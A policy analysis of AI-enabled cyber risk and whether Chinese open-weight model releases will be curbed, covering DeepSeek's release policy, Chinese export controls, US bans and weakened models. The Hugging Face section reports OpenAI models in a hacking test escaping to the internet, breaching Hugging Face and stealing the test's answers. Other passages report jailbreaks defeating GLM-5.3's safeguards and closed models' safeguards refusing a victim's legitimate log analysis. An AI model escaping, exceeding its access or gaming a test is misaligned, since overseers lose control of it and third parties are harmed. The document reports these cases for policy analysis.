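The GovAI study suggests that AI would be most dangerous if it removed the difficulty of building elite exploits, but Murray and colleagues found no single factor as important as that. They modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware by criminal syndicates and disruption of infrastructure by second-tier states. For each, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

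The AI of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. This conflicts with CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately resourced attackers gain the most, and it does not support the idea that AI generally favours states.

The two studies may both be right, since they cover different attacks. A worm spreads by itself, so one capable and willing person is enough, and whatever stops nearly everyone from launching one matters a great deal. Ransomware gangs already know how to break in, so AI adds to their output in smaller ways, by helping them make more attempts, succeed more often and target richer victims.

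Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The simulated experts were often more cautious than the human ones, particularly about how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The estimates are also based on two benchmarks from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what current models can do.

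### Strategic harm

The breach of the US personnel office, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to China, shows why it is hard to put a dollar value on strategic harm. The breach's estimated cost of $760 million is fairly small next to NotPetya's. But the hackers took security clearance data on millions of Americans, which could help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit or blackmail for years afterwards. The GovAI study leaves out such harm because no one can say what it is worth and because much of the evidence is classified.

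Sabotage can also be important even when it does little direct economic damage. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The direct economic damage was limited, but the attack may have delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by several months. Building the worm cost perhaps $3 million to $20 million, while the whole operation, including spies and a replica of the equipment, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

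Those costs suggest that the fourth premise is most accurate for this kind of harm. A criminal could perhaps have paid for the code, but not for the rest of the operation, and would have had no use for the result. The scale and secrecy that stolen weights allow would also be especially useful for this work. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting described theft of model weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk as well as a problem for the company that loses them.

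Sabotage prepared for a war does no visible damage until someone uses it, so it adds nothing to yearly losses even if it is the most dangerous thing a state's hackers do. Suppose hidden access to power and transport systems would let one side cause $100 billion in damage in a war. If the yearly chance of war between top states is 0.4% to 4%, the expected cost is $400 million to $4 billion a year, a range that includes the value of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025. That estimate leaves out deaths and any effect on who wins the war.

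## Whether open-weight releases will be restricted or stopped

Graham Webster of Stanford University writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Chinese companies make practically all up-to-date open-weight language models. Whether criminals keep getting better free models therefore depends mainly on a few Chinese companies and their government. Both the companies and the government began to set conditions on new releases in the second half of 2026, though most releases have continued.

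### What withdrawal can mean

People who talk about withdrawing open-weight models may mean any of five things.

| Measure | Models already published | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the files | Existing copies still work, and people can go on sharing them | No effect |
| Ending releases | No effect | Available only through an app or API, if at all |
| Releasing weaker versions | No effect | Anyone can download them, but they lack some abilities |
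| Releasing later | No effect | Anyone can download them after a delay |
| Banning use in a country | People there who obey the law stop using them | The same |

Deleting the files achieves the least, although Webster notes that a company might do it anyway to show it was following a new rule. Ending, weakening or delaying releases affects how soon attackers get a better model than the ones they already have.

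Attackers can use whichever open model is best, so cutting them off from new models would require every company to stop releasing them. That is hard to achieve one company at a time. Suppose five companies publish strong models and each has a 70% chance of stopping within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is only about 17%. The last company still publishing would also have more reason to continue, since it could gain the users the others had given up. A government order could stop all five at once, so Beijing's decisions matter more than those of any single company.

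### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage serious risks from its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will grade each model separately in each area, so a model that trails its rivals overall could still get a high risk level for hacking (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). The table follows 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

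| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to the strongest open-weight model or better, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict countermeasures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limit |

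DeepSeek will switch off its online safeguards to test every model it plans to publish. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek could still publish a model after taking any of these steps.

The policy is less strict than it looks because its levels depend on what other companies have released. If DeepSeek judged hacking by ExploitBench alone, a new model that scored 50% would be at L1, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. A model that scored 70% would be at L2, and only one that matched GPT-6 Astra's 100% would reach L3. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, so a DeepSeek model might seldom reach L3 for building exploits. It could reach L3 sooner for finding flaws, where GLM-5.3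 has already matched Mythos 5.

The thresholds also rise when another company publishes a model that is better at hacking, and DeepSeek can then publish one nearly as good at L1. The policy might stop DeepSeek from being the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability, but it would do little to stop DeepSeek from following another company. If the other Chinese companies stopped publishing, though, the strongest open model would stay the same, and nearly every improved DeepSeek model would need the committee's approval.

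OpenAI used a similar comparison in 2025. That July, it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, which included fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks. It then decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and published it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps shifting and that no outsider oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

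The research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models (Actualno, 2026). By that standard, DeepSeek's new policy is a real change. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside safety organisation, Concordia AI, to assess a version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the results came out on 25 November (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

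But outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's most important decision. The company's limits rest mainly on expert judgement, and it keeps its own record of the safety margin that an L3 release requires. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

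DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights and has not said it will withhold any particular model. It writes that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

### China's proposed export controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. Two of its sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

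On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Six would be prohibited exports, which no company could send abroad, and 17 would be restricted exports, which require a licence. The law firm Akin lists them in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The weights of a large model would fall into the restricted group if the model met any one of three tests:

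- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures, which include performance, usage and safety.

No released Chinese model appears to meet the first test. The largest took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models, including Kimi K3, meet the second test. DeepSeek's and Z.AI's models are smaller, but the top-ten test could still cover them. A developer could avoid the second test by building a model slightly under 2 trillion parameters, but Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

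The controls would exempt AI technology that is already public, and companies that wanted to publish a restricted model would get a licence automatically. Selling access through an API would not need a licence.

Under these exemptions, a company would have to apply for an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's computers, but it would get automatic approval to publish the same weights to the whole world, and the bank could then download them. In this form, the controls would mostly affect models whose weights are already private.

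The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies cannot rely on the exemptions until the ministry issues final rules. Automatic licences would apply only to restricted technology, not to prohibited technology. The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If officials decided that a general-purpose model fitted this description, its developer could not get a licence to publish it. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to remove hacking ability before they release a model.

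One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing is gathering information before it decides what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to an account run by China's state broadcaster and quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. So far, registration has not been much of an obstacle, at least for these two companies.

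Public consultation on the changes ended on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described them as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Until the final version appears, companies have a reason to publish large models early, because weights that are already public would be exempt.

### Models with less hacking ability

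Some Chinese developers have begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough for people to do real harm with them.

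For an open model, leaving attack techniques out of the training data is more useful than training the model to refuse, because fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge of them to recover. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Programming ability still helps with hacking, and a skilled user could add the missing material later.

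Attackers can also keep using the previous version of a model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, so if its successor is worse at hacking, criminals have no reason to switch. A weaker release keeps them from improving but doesn't reduce what they can already do.

### American proposals to ban Chinese models

The United States cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can forbid Americans to use them. In July the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The reason given was national security. In October The Straits Times still described American sanctions on China's AI industry as a possibility.

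Congress has pressured individual companies. In April, two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, over their use of Chinese AI. According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and gets its Chinese ones through approved American suppliers.

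A ban on named models would be hard to enforce even against honest companies, because developers build new models on old ones. When Rakuten AI 3.0 came out in March as Japan's largest model, people found from its configuration files that it was based on DeepSeek V3. American officials would have to decide whether a ban on DeepSeek V3 also covered Rakuten's model, and then find every other model built on DeepSeek V3.

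Criminals would ignore such a ban, but it could still reduce the supply of open models by cutting Chinese developers' income from American customers. Z.AI, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. Without American income, publishing the next model might no longer be worth the cost.

American policy on open models is also less developed than its policy on closed ones. The White House's voluntary programme for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly did not cover open models in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

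### What a developer loses and gains by giving a model away

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model and charges $1 per million tokens, of which 60 cents pays for computing. It recovers the training cost after selling 500 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, other companies can sell access to the same model without paying for training. If they push the price down to 65 cents, the developer has to sell 4,000 trillion tokens to break even, eight times as many as before.

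Although these figures are invented, the problem they illustrate is real. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use it commercially without paying or registering. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies have given up revenue in exchange for users and recognition around the world.

By April 2026 Alibaba had kept its top model private for the first time, and in November it released its latest flagship Qwen model without the full version's weights. Meta, which once promoted open models more vocally than almost any other large American company, has also retreated from them, according to Dawn. That leaves France's Mistral largely alone among Western developers in championing open release. No law forced Meta to do this, so open releases can decline without government action.

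But open release has won Chinese companies many users. On OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the shift was probably smaller elsewhere. Price is one attraction. SAN reports that some Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with about $4 for similar American ones, and that Coinbase has cut its AI spending nearly in half, partly by switching. Open models also appeal to customers because nobody can switch off a model that they run on their own computers. Some businesses noticed this advantage when the June order took Fable 5 off the market.

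A developer that is behind may gain by giving its model away, because this limits what the leaders can charge. Once it catches up, giving its model away loses it more revenue, since it could charge high prices itself. If this is right, Chinese companies will stop releasing their weights as they approach the frontier, even if nobody worries about hackers. Alibaba may be an early example.

The Chinese government gains influence from these releases. Japan's government helped pay for Rakuten's model and for another that Abeja built on Qwen. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organization as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. But the developers bear most of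 the cost. If the releases stopped making commercial sense, Beijing might have to pay to keep them going.

### How to tell an economic motive from a security one

Keeping a whole model private both protects revenue and keeps the weights from criminals, so the decision alone is poor evidence of the company's motive, though its timing can help. When Alibaba first kept its best model private in the spring, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI went on publishing theirs. Webster inferred from this that Alibaba was following its own strategy, not a government order. Alibaba's November decision is harder to interpret because it came after the ministry's proposal and because Alibaba had also reduced the model's hacking ability.

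Some restrictions would protect a company's revenue or reduce misuse, but not both. A company that cared only about revenue could publish its weights under a licence that forbids others to sell access. This would protect its income from honest competitors, but criminals would ignore the licence, so no one would be safer. A company that cared only about preventing hacking could remove that ability and give the rest of the model away. Reducing hacking ability, as Tencent and Moonshot did, earns a company little, so it suggests a concern about misuse or a wish to comply with the proposed export ban.

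The Chinese government also has mixed motives for its proposed export controls. The Commerce Ministry says that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code to threaten China's security and everyone else's, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk accepts that the controls on hacking tools are mainly for security, but thinks those on model weights are mainly to protect intellectual property. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the two, quoting a 2020 speech in which he said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

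Automatic approval for open releases fits neither aim well, because publishing weights gives them to criminals and gives away much of the intellectual property. The exemption makes more sense if Beijing wants to keep the benefits of open release for now and have a legal way to end it later.

That power could also be useful in negotiations. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare earth processing. In Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the analyst Lian Jye Su interprets the proposal as a response to Western rules on AI and telecommunications. Open weights are an awkward bargaining tool, though, because Beijing can't withhold a published model from a single country as it can rare earths. It could only threaten to hold back the next model, and doing so would also hurt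 the countries it wants to win over.

American companies also have mixed motives. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on the two companies' own prices. Their security argument could still be correct, and open weights make it unusually easy to check, because AISI and CAISI can download a Chinese model and measure how well it hacks without relying on the companies' claims.

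The motive for a restriction affects how long it is likely to last. A company that closed its models to make money might open them again if it fell behind. One that withheld a model because of its hacking ability might publish it after a rival released an equally capable one, as DeepSeek's policy would allow. A government that restricted releases to keep bargaining power might change its mind whenever its relations with other countries changed.

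### The case that open releases will continue

On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China (2026). Officials below him have been more cautious. China's planning ministry has tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse them. These rules may slow releases, but the government would have little reason to write them if it meant to end releases soon.

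Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the October proposal as Beijing's way of showing that it could cut off the supply, not as a sign that it is about to. The state broadcaster likewise said the aim was to set clear boundaries, not simply to restrict exports. 聯合新聞網's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權* reports that MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% and Z.AI's by more than 8% in one day that week. Investors may have been relieved, though share prices move for many reasons.

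Releases are better evidence than official statements. After the US government restricted Mythos 5 in June, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania predicted that China would not want models at that level to be open either. In August, a month after the ministry's meetings, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. It released the weights two weeks after announcing the model, once it had warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Mollick could still be right about models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, since nobody has yet had to decide whether to publish one.

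Much of the American technology industry also wants open releases to continue. In July many large companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later. The Decoder notes that most of the signatories have a business interest in such models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, Google also develops its own, and many of the others want Anthropic and OpenAI to have less market power. OpenAI's signature appears to conflict with its reported lobbying, unless the company objects only to Chinese open models.

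The chipmaker Nvidia and 36 other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX, have formed an alliance to share open models, data and security tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not members. The alliance followed a break-in at the hosting site Hugging Face, which OpenAI later traced to two of its models that had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

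This incident is a good example of an open model helping a victim when closed ones would not. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer. A closed model with lighter safeguards for vetted users could have done the same job, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need open weights. Nvidia has its own reason to prefer open models, since it gains customers for its chips as more companies run models on their own computers.

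### Signs of a lasting stop

A single closed model is weak evidence, because companies have always kept some models private and may publish others late. The signs below would be stronger evidence.

| What to watch | Lasting stop | Delay or selective release |
|---|---|---|
| China's final export rules | Publishing weights needs an ordinary licence, or is forbidden | Automatic approval remains |
| The best models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI | All three keep them private for several releases in a row | The weights follow within weeks or months |
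| The weights that do come out | Only small or outdated models | Strong at programming but weak at hacking |
| DeepSeek's L2 decisions | It withholds models even after a rival publishes an equal one | It publishes once a rival has done so |

Webster suggested in July watching for companies that used to publish their best models and then release only closed ones. Alibaba already fits that description, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are now the ones to watch. Testers could compare each new open model with its predecessor to tell whether a company is holding back only hacking ability. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3 at programming but scored below K3's 32% on ExploitBench, that would suggest Moonshot was doing so.

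An agreement between governments would be a stronger sign that open-weight releases will be restricted than any one company's actions. When China announced its proposal in October, it was also making progress in talks with the United States on AI safety and a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. If the two countries agreed to limit open weights, companies would find it much harder to wait for a rival to publish first.

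A stop in open-weight releases would take time to show up in the measurements. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best closed models when Z.AI published its weights at the end of August. If nobody publishes an open model that is better at hacking, it will be ten months behind at the end of February 2027. Ten months is the longest lag AISI has estimated for any recent period, so the gap would be clearly unusual only after that.

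Even then, the cause might be that Chinese companies could not build a better model, perhaps for lack of chips. Testers could check by trying the models those companies sell through their APIs. If none came close to GPT-6 Astra at hacking, the companies would have no such model to release. If one matched it and its weights stayed private for many months, the company would be choosing to withhold them.

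## What an end to open releases would change for criminals, states and defenders

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models tomorrow, criminals would keep the ones they have and miss only the improvements in later models.

### What criminals would keep

Criminals could still fine-tune the old models and write better software to direct them. Much of the speed of the Vapor Panda attacks came from ARTEX, and programs like it can improve even if the model inside them doesn't. Removing the old models' safeguards would take little effort. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

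An old model can also keep producing new attacks, because software companies keep publishing fixes. A fix in public code can reveal the flaw before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox this way. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

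Getting to that point cost much more. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, which is ten times the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale but well within a criminal syndicate's. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. An old model therefore becomes less useful as software gets safer, but probably slowly, and even more slowly against organisations that install updates late.

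People disagree about how much harm newer open models add. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden jump in risk, and noted that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Later that month, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

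This autumn's attacks don't show what an end to open releases would change. They increased soon after GLM-5.3's release, but Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek, which had already published capable models. Vapor Panda's campaign would probably have gone ahead even if Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3 private.

### Where criminals could get something newer

If open releases ended, criminals who wanted a newer model would need more of the stolen keys and resold accounts that many already use. They would also look for the closed model with the weakest safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A poorly protected closed model could partly replace the best open one, at least until its provider fixed the jailbreaks.

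Companies that kept their best models private might still publish small ones. These would help criminals only if they became better at hacking than GLM-5.3. That could happen, because small models can catch up with older large ones, as Uren believes Qwen 3.6 has done for ordinary break-ins. Criminals' ability might therefore keep rising after companies stopped releasing their best models, though more slowly than the frontier.

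Ending open releases would also make stolen weights more valuable. A stolen model could remain better for years than anything criminals could download, and a thief who needed money would have more reason to sell it.

The thief would also have to keep the secret for longer. At the illustrative rate of one leak every five years, the chance of a leak would be 33% over two years, compared with 10% to 14% over six to nine months. Any leak after a long stop in open releases would give criminals several years of progress at once. Ending open releases therefore depends on good security at the companies that keep their models private. Some of those companies would be new to guarding weights, because they had little reason to do so when they gave them away.

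### States that can steal or build models, and states that can't

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights openly, the Chinese government would lose very little. Its agencies and contractors could still use DeepSeek's newest model through the company's API or ask for the weights, while foreign hackers and defenders would not get the model. The United States would still have its own developers. Russia would have more reason to steal weights, and so would North Korea and Iran, though they might struggle to find enough chips to run a large model at scale.

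The gap between these states and criminals would therefore widen, but damage would not necessarily increase. On the GovAI study's figures, the danger of a destructive worm rises most when thousands of individuals become able to build one, and an end to open releases would delay that.

Most governments cannot build a frontier model or count on stealing one. Their hackers depend on the same free downloads and commercial accounts as criminals, so without open releases they too would fall behind the leading powers. These governments could still buy tools from surveillance companies, if those companies had access to better models.

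Their defences are a bigger worry. The American order of June 2026 also cut off government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection against another cutoff, but they warn that this protection depends on what Beijing and Washington allow.

Building a national model is a poor alternative for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a budget that covers a frontier model today would cover an eighth of one in three years. Two countries also control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Smaller states could instead negotiate guaranteed access or pool their money with neighbours. They could also keep running the last open models, which would be better than nothing in an emergency.

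### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's AI tools helped detect the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to learn which credentials the agent had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

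Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying those commands from a criminal preparing to use them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The credentials in the log also never left its systems.

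Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had been taking a hacking test with their refusals reduced. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's database to steal the test's answers. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI for analysis, they would have gone to the company whose models had attacked it.

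Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the odd result that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped the company respond. The case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from a model they can run privately, but weaker evidence that they need the newest one, because GLM-5.2 could reconstruct an attack by models of the leading American class despite being far behind them at building exploits.

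More than 70 companies argued in a July letter that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Their argument is more convincing for finding flaws before an attacker does than for reading logs afterwards. If open releases stopped, defenders could still use GLM-5.2 to read logs, but those who rely on private models would gradually become worse at finding the flaws that newer models can exploit.

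Many organisations would find even the old models hard to use. Renting eight H200 chips, enough to run GLM-5.2, costs $576 a day at $3 an hour each. A small hospital could afford that for a week but probably has nobody who could set up the model during a break-in.

### Vetted access and more time to patch

Defenders could use closed models with lighter safeguards instead of open ones. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the break-in. The programme had existed since February, so the main problem in July may have been that nobody had arranged access in advance. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards, and advises defenders to have a suitable private model ready before they need it.

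Vetted access works best for large companies and security firms, which can pass a review and protect the account. Smaller organisations would mostly benefit through the firms they hire. Defenders abroad would still have to trust the US government not to cut them off, and every defender would have to send sensitive data to the provider. Jake Moore of the security company ESET warns in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* that if safeguards keep getting in the way, companies will switch to models without them. Once open releases ended, those models would steadily fall behind.

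The other argument for restricting releases is that it gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues think the limited release of Mythos Preview did this. Ending open releases could extend that head start from less than five months to years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it also acknowledges in its study that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

But extra time protects only those who install the fixes, and several respondents in the GovAI survey doubted that a few months was long enough. The Firefox experiment also shows that publishing a fix can help attackers who have only an old open model. Ament and colleagues therefore want software companies to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. These changes would help whether or not open releases stop. Extra time still helps when security staff are overloaded, as many were after October's disclosures,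 because they can deal with the most serious flaws first.

### Three possible futures

The table compares what would happen if open releases continue, if they come later or with less hacking ability, and if they stop. The figures for continued releases are based on AISI's finding that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The middle column assumes an extra delay of six months. The last column assumes that the best open model for hacking remains GLM-5.3, which was four months behind closed models when Z.AI published it in August 2026.

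| | Releases continue | Releases are delayed or weakened | Releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in August 2027 | 4 to 7 months | 10 to 13 months | 16 months |
| Lag in August 2028 | 4 to 7 months | 10 to 13 months | 28 months |
| Criminals | Gain each new ability within months | Gain it later, or when someone restores it | Improve slowly, unless a better model leaks |
| States that can steal or build | Stay several months ahead | Stay further ahead | Pull further ahead every month |
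| Other states | Can download what criminals can | Wait as long as criminals do | Need another country's permission to use the best models |
| Defenders with vetted access | Get a short head start | Get a longer one | Get one that keeps growing |
| Other defenders | Get new private tools when criminals do | Get them later, perhaps with less ability to find flaws | Keep the old ones |

Delaying open releases would lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones by a fixed amount, while stopping them would make the lag grow indefinitely. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of 10 to 13 months means they can handle tasks 4 to 7 times as long as open models can. After a stop, they could handle tasks about 11 times as long in August 2027 and 60 times as long a year later. The trend may not last that long, and the ability to handle longer tasks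 doesn't translate directly into more damage.

Short delays achieve much less. Axios reports that Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before releasing it publicly. Two weeks is enough time to warn some software companies about flaws, but not enough for most users to install the fixes.

### Whether weakened models stay weak

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. In figures Moonshot published, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

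The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on this test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still did better than its predecessor, so criminals who switched to it would gain some ability, though less than they would have without the cuts. Epoch thinks it might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox. The cuts could also make the model less useful to defenders, because Moonshot's test covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

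Someone could then try to train the missing ability back in. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the cuts probably didn't affect whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training.

Research on other subjects suggests that the stage at which a developer removes knowledge from a model greatly affects how hard it is to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to keep small models ignorant of medicine, then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary one. Removing the knowledge after training was not much more durable than leaving medical documents out of the training data. Leaving them out and also suppressing the subject throughout training was far more durable. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, recovery then took 20 times as much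 text as after only leaving the documents out.

Even so, the most resistant model recovered after further training on about 2 million tokens, 0.01% of the amount in its original training. It remained worse at answering medical questions for longer, so it regained the ability to predict text about a subject more easily than the ability to use that knowledge.

Hacking skill could be easier or harder to restore than medical knowledge. Hacking depends heavily on programming, which developers want to keep, so they can remove less of what it builds on. But long attacks also require practice, and training a model through practice takes more skill and computing than giving it documents to read. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking contests before releasing it, the result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model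 of the time.

Most criminals could not do this kind of training themselves, but once one capable group restores a model and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. A weakened release would therefore delay amateurs only until someone with more skill and money shared a restored version.
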